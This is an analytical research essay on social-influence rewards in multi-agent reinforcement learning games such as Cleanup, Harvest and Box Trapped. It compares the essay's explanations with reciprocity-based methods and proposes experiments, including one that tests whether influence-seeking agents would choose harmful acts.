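### Sharing information about apples

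The movement code in Cleanup suggests one way influence could help agents cooperate. An agent gains influence by revealing something that others cannot see, and the others use the information to find apples. Cleaners may benefit most, because knowing when apples have grown would save them from walking to an empty field when they could be cleaning the river. They would then give up less by cleaning.

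In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) found that trained selfish agents in Harvest picked their apples, on average, when only a tenth of the episode had passed, compared with half for a group that harvests evenly. Finding apples is therefore not the main difficulty, and directing selfish agents to more apples would help them strip the map even sooner.

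The basic influence reward roughly doubled the score of plain A3C in both Cleanup and Harvest. If shared information were the main mechanism, the reward should have helped much more in Cleanup. The message experiment fits this explanation somewhat better, since the correlation between being influenced and earning reward was twice as high in Cleanup as in Harvest.

### Easier coordination

Jaques and colleagues hypothesise that agents become better coordinated when they learn to increase the mutual information between their actions. However, mutual information measures only how closely the actions depend on each other. Suppose two agents in Cleanup each spend half their time at the river. If they take turns, so that one is always cleaning while the other picks apples, the mutual information between their choices is ln 2, or 0.69. It is also 0.69 if they always go together and leave the river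 unattended half the time.

If one agent always cleans and the other always picks, the mutual information between their actions is zero. Yet permanent roles can work very well. In Xiang and colleagues' best Cleanup group, each agent specialised. If influence works through coordination, agents rewarded for it should take turns or respond to changes at the river instead of settling into fixed roles.

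Agents in a fully cooperative game have no conflict of interest and only need to coordinate, so this explanation predicts clear gains there. The results in the earlier comparisons were mostly poor. The influence reward brought no significant improvement in Treasure Hunt, did not solve the two-switch maze, and did worse than the underlying algorithm alone when agents chased prey. These tests give the explanation little support, though they came from researchers proposing other methods, who may not have tuned the influence reward well.

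The snowdrift game is a more favourable case, and influence agents clearly outscored plain A2C in it. Clearing a snowdrift benefits even the agent that does it, so the group mainly has to settle who will do the clearing.

### Staying close to others

The decentralised version rewards an agent only for influencing agents it can see, which gives it a reason to keep others in view. If its influence on each neighbour averages 0.1 nats per step, then at the best weight for Cleanup, 0.620, keeping one more agent in view for 16 steps earns about as much reward as an apple.

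In Cleanup, staying near other agents could help if the group gathers at the river and hurt if it gathers in the field. In Harvest, five agents crowding into one patch would probably strip it. The decentralised version scored highest of the three influence versions in Cleanup and lowest in Harvest, which is consistent with this explanation, but the versions also differ in training length and networks. Staying near others cannot explain the gains of the basic version, which rewards influence at any distance.

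An earlier video game experiment shows more clearly what agents do when they seek control over others. In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) designed an opponent that tries to keep its own options open, reduce the player's options, and stay where its actions can affect what the player perceives next. They call the quantity behind the third aim *transfer empowerment*, which is the highest mutual information the opponent could achieve between its next few actions and the player's later perceptions.

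In a simple arena, transfer empowerment was high near the player and faded with distance. Guckelsberger and colleagues conclude that an opponent that aimed only to maximize it would move closer. The opponents in the experiments combined this aim with two others, and some kept their distance. One stayed in its own half of the arena and shot the player only when the player entered. Jaques and colleagues nonetheless describe the agents as simply staying near the player.

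Neither proximity nor control made the opponents helpful. In one level, the opponent could stand on triggers that made turrets fire at the player from the other side of a wall. Transfer empowerment was highest on and around the triggers whose turrets could hit the player, and the opponent used those triggers to fire at the player.

In another level, the opponent pushed the player into lava and blocked the way out. When Guckelsberger and colleagues let the opponent heal the player, it still pushed the player into the lava, but healed them just enough to keep them alive and too weak to escape. The opponent retained more control while the player was alive. When the researchers gave less weight to the opponent's own options, it let the player die.

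The same framework can also produce helpers. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) describes companion characters that try to increase the player's options. This gives them a reason to protect the player, for example by shooting its enemies. The companion and the opponent differ in whether they value the player's options positively or negatively, and the influence reward has no term for this distinction.

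These opponents planned their moves in small, hand-picked scenarios instead of learning them. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can use control over another to do harm, but not how often influence-trained agents in Cleanup or Harvest would do so.

### Wanting apples less

An influence reward could preserve the Harvest commons simply by giving agents something to do besides picking apples. This is an inference from the runs that Jaques and colleagues excluded, in which one agent never learned to collect apples and the group's reward was very high. They do not propose this explanation for their results.

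A weaker incentive to pick apples could raise the total harvest, because slower picking leaves more apples on the patch and empty spots regrow faster when more apples are nearby. Suppose a patch has 20 spots. If 10 are empty and each has at least three apples nearby, the patch grows 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 apples per step on average. If 16 are empty and each has only one apple nearby, it grows 16 × 0.005 = 0.08.

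Excluding agents that collected nothing would not rule this out. The best basic setting in Harvest had three influencers, and each could have learned the game but still picked somewhat fewer apples. If all five agents picked more slowly, even the equality-weighted score would not reveal the cause.

However, the gains in Cleanup cannot easily be explained by agents placing less weight on apples. Such an agent loses less by leaving the field, but it still has no reason to clean the river.

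The message experiment is further evidence against this explanation, because influence did not compete directly with apples and the group still scored about twice as much as plain A3C in Harvest. These agents' high entropy bonus could also have slowed over-picking by making them act more randomly. But the basic influence agents had a smaller entropy bonus than their baseline, so randomness cannot explain both results.

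The four explanations can all be partly right. The following table gives an experiment for each.

| Explanation | Experiment | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Information about unseen apples | Let every agent see the whole map | The gain from influence largely disappears |
| Easier coordination | Have all agents share one reward | Influence still helps |
| Staying close to others | Replace influence with a fixed reward for each agent in view | Most of the decentralised version's gain remains |
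| Wanting apples less | Replace influence with an unrelated rewarded task | Most of the gain in Harvest remains |

### What Box Trapped can show

Box Trapped is Jaques and colleagues' most direct test of whether influence leads agents to help each other. Agents with the influence reward freed the trapped agent in 88% of episodes, while trained A3C agents never did.

This confirms that agents learn to perform an influential action when rewarded for it. It does not separate influence from help, because the strongly influential action was also the helpful one. The agent outside could open the box or keep collecting apples, but had no equally powerful way to harm the other agent.

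Reversing the game would separate influence from helping. Both agents would start free, and one could lock the other in the box. If being locked in changed the second agent's behaviour as sharply as being released did in the original game, the influence reward at that moment would be just as high.

Over a whole episode, an agent might still do better by leaving the other free, because a free agent can react on every step while a trapped one has little reason to react. Seeking influence could therefore favour partners that remain responsive. But a partner can be responsive without being well off, like the victim whose opponent kept it alive in the lava.

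### Reciprocity as a contrast

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues obtained cooperation by controlling *how* agents respond to one another. (Tom Eccles also led the study of communication biases described earlier.) They trained one selfish agent, the innovator, with four imitators. The innovator learned only from the game's reward. The imitators also lost reward when their behaviour was more or less "nice" than the innovator's:

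$$r_{\text{int}} = -\big(N_{\text{imitator}} - N_{\text{innovator}}\big)^2$$

N is a running total of niceness in which older actions count less. If the innovator's total is 4 and an imitator's is 1, the penalty before scaling is 9. The imitator can remove it by being nicer. If the innovator becomes selfish, the imitator can reduce the penalty only by becoming less nice too.

Eccles and colleagues measured niceness in two ways. In one, they wrote a rule for each game. An agent in Cleanup earned niceness by removing waste, and an agent in Harvest earned more for picking an apple with others nearby than for picking an isolated one. In the other, a network estimated how much each of the innovator's actions raised the reward the imitator could expect:

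$$n(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here V is the imitator's expected future reward given the innovator's situation s, and Q is the same expectation once the innovator has taken action a. If an action raises the expectation from 20 to 23, its niceness is 3, and if an action lowers the expectation, its niceness is negative. The influence reward has no such sign, so it doesn't distinguish changes that lower another agent's expected reward from changes that raise it.

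Both measures led the innovator to behave more cooperatively in both games. In Cleanup, the innovator periodically went to clean the river and several imitators joined it. In Harvest, groups using the learned measure at first became efficient enough to deplete the apples, but their rewards recovered as the imitators learned to match the innovator's restraint.

The innovator cooperated because selfishness no longer increased its reward. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues explain in *The Imitation Game* (2019), a short version of the paper, that the imitators respond quickly, so good behaviour by the innovator leads to good behaviour by everyone. An agent that cleans the river alone may get little in return, but one that brings four others to the river can expect many more apples.

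To check whether the innovator affected the imitators, Eccles and colleagues trained another network to predict agents' actions in Cleanup. They measured influence by the strength of the network's internal links between agents.

| Group | Influence of innovator on imitators | Influence of imitators on innovator |
|---|---|---|
| Imitators using a written rule | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Imitators using learned niceness | 0.35 | 0.21 |

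The same measure was 0.27 between selfish A3C agents. The innovator therefore influenced imitators with learned niceness only slightly more than selfish agents influenced one another, yet the imitators' final reward was close to that of the groups with the written rule. This suggests that the direction of the response matters more than its strength. The comparison is rough, because influence measured with separately trained networks may not be on the same scale.

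Two further tests support the idea that direction matters. When imitators copied the innovator's policy but had no reward for matching its niceness, the group did no better than selfish agents. When Eccles and colleagues put several copies of a trained innovator together without imitators and continued training, cleaning and collective reward soon fell, because the innovators' cooperation had depended on how the others responded.

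Influence agents might develop reciprocity by chance, if the easiest way to affect others is to return their cooperation. But the reward would be just as high for influencing a partner that responds to cooperation by defecting, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma example. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) similarly concludes that the original measure "has limited utility as a mechanism to incentivize cooperation". Its own method measures how each action changes another agent's expected *return* and has agents reciprocate on that basis.

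A reward formula can include other agents' welfare without direct access to their rewards. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, agents estimated how well others were doing, and these estimates were enough to start and sustain cooperation in Cleanup, Harvest and a third game, Escape Room. In Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards produced more apples, but the extra apples went to only a few of them.

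### Experiments that could decide

Cooperation in Cleanup is weak evidence for any particular mechanism, because several very different rewards produce it. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) lists social value orientation, random social preferences, matching others' niceness and social influence among the rewards that have worked there. All of these concern other agents, so the list does not show whether a reward with no social content would also work.

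#### An unrelated bonus of equal size

One way to find out is to replace the influence reward with an unrelated bonus of the same average size. A constant bonus on every step would be a poor control because episodes have a fixed length. The agent would collect the same total bonus whatever it did, so the bonus would not change which behaviour is best.

Researchers could instead give an agent the sequence of influence rewards recorded in another training run. These rewards would have the same size and variability, but they would not depend on the agent's actions. If its group did as well as a group trained with the real influence reward, the gain would come from a side effect of adding a fluctuating reward, not from learning to influence others.

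Testing the weaker-appetite explanation requires a bonus that the agent has to work for, such as a reward for stepping on coloured squares in a certain order. The squares should be spread across the map so that they don't draw agents towards the river or away from the apples. Researchers would adjust the bonus until agents earned as much from it as the influence agents earned from influence, and phase it in at the same rate. If the squares raised the score in Harvest as much as influence did, distraction would be enough to explain that gain. If influence raised it much more, the social content of influence would explain part of the gain.

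The closest existing comparison is with the curiosity reward, which scored about the same as influence in Xiang and colleagues' short Cleanup runs. However, the curiosity reward is related to the task, because it encourages agents to explore the map where they have to find apples and waste.

#### A game where the most influential act is harmful

A second experiment would give an agent a mildly influential way to help its partner and a strongly influential way to harm it. Suppose the agent does nothing on 80% of steps, helps on 10% and harms on 10%. The partner turns left with probability 0.5 after nothing, 0.7 after help and 0.99 after harm, because turning left is the only way to escape. On average, the partner turns left with probability 0.569. The influence reward is then 0.036 for helping and 0.511 for harming, about 14 times as much.

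Neither helping nor harming should affect the agent's own reward from the game, so that the influence reward is its only reason to choose one over the other. If agents still mostly helped, some feature of learning would have to favour cooperation in a way the formula does not. If they mostly harmed, the helping seen in Box Trapped would be due to the design of that game.

A matching version in which the strong act is helpful and the weak one harmful would guard against a simple preference for one button. Researchers should also fix the influence weight before measuring how well the partner does. Otherwise, tuning could remove the harmful behaviour that the experiment is meant to detect.

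#### Switching the reward off

Eccles and colleagues' test without imitators suggests another experiment. Researchers could take agents that have already learned to cooperate, remove the influence reward, and continue training them on apples and fines alone. If cooperation survived, the reward would have helped the group find behavior that was stable for selfish learners. If cooperation collapsed while a comparison group that kept the reward went on cooperating, the agents would have been cooperating only because influence was still rewarded.
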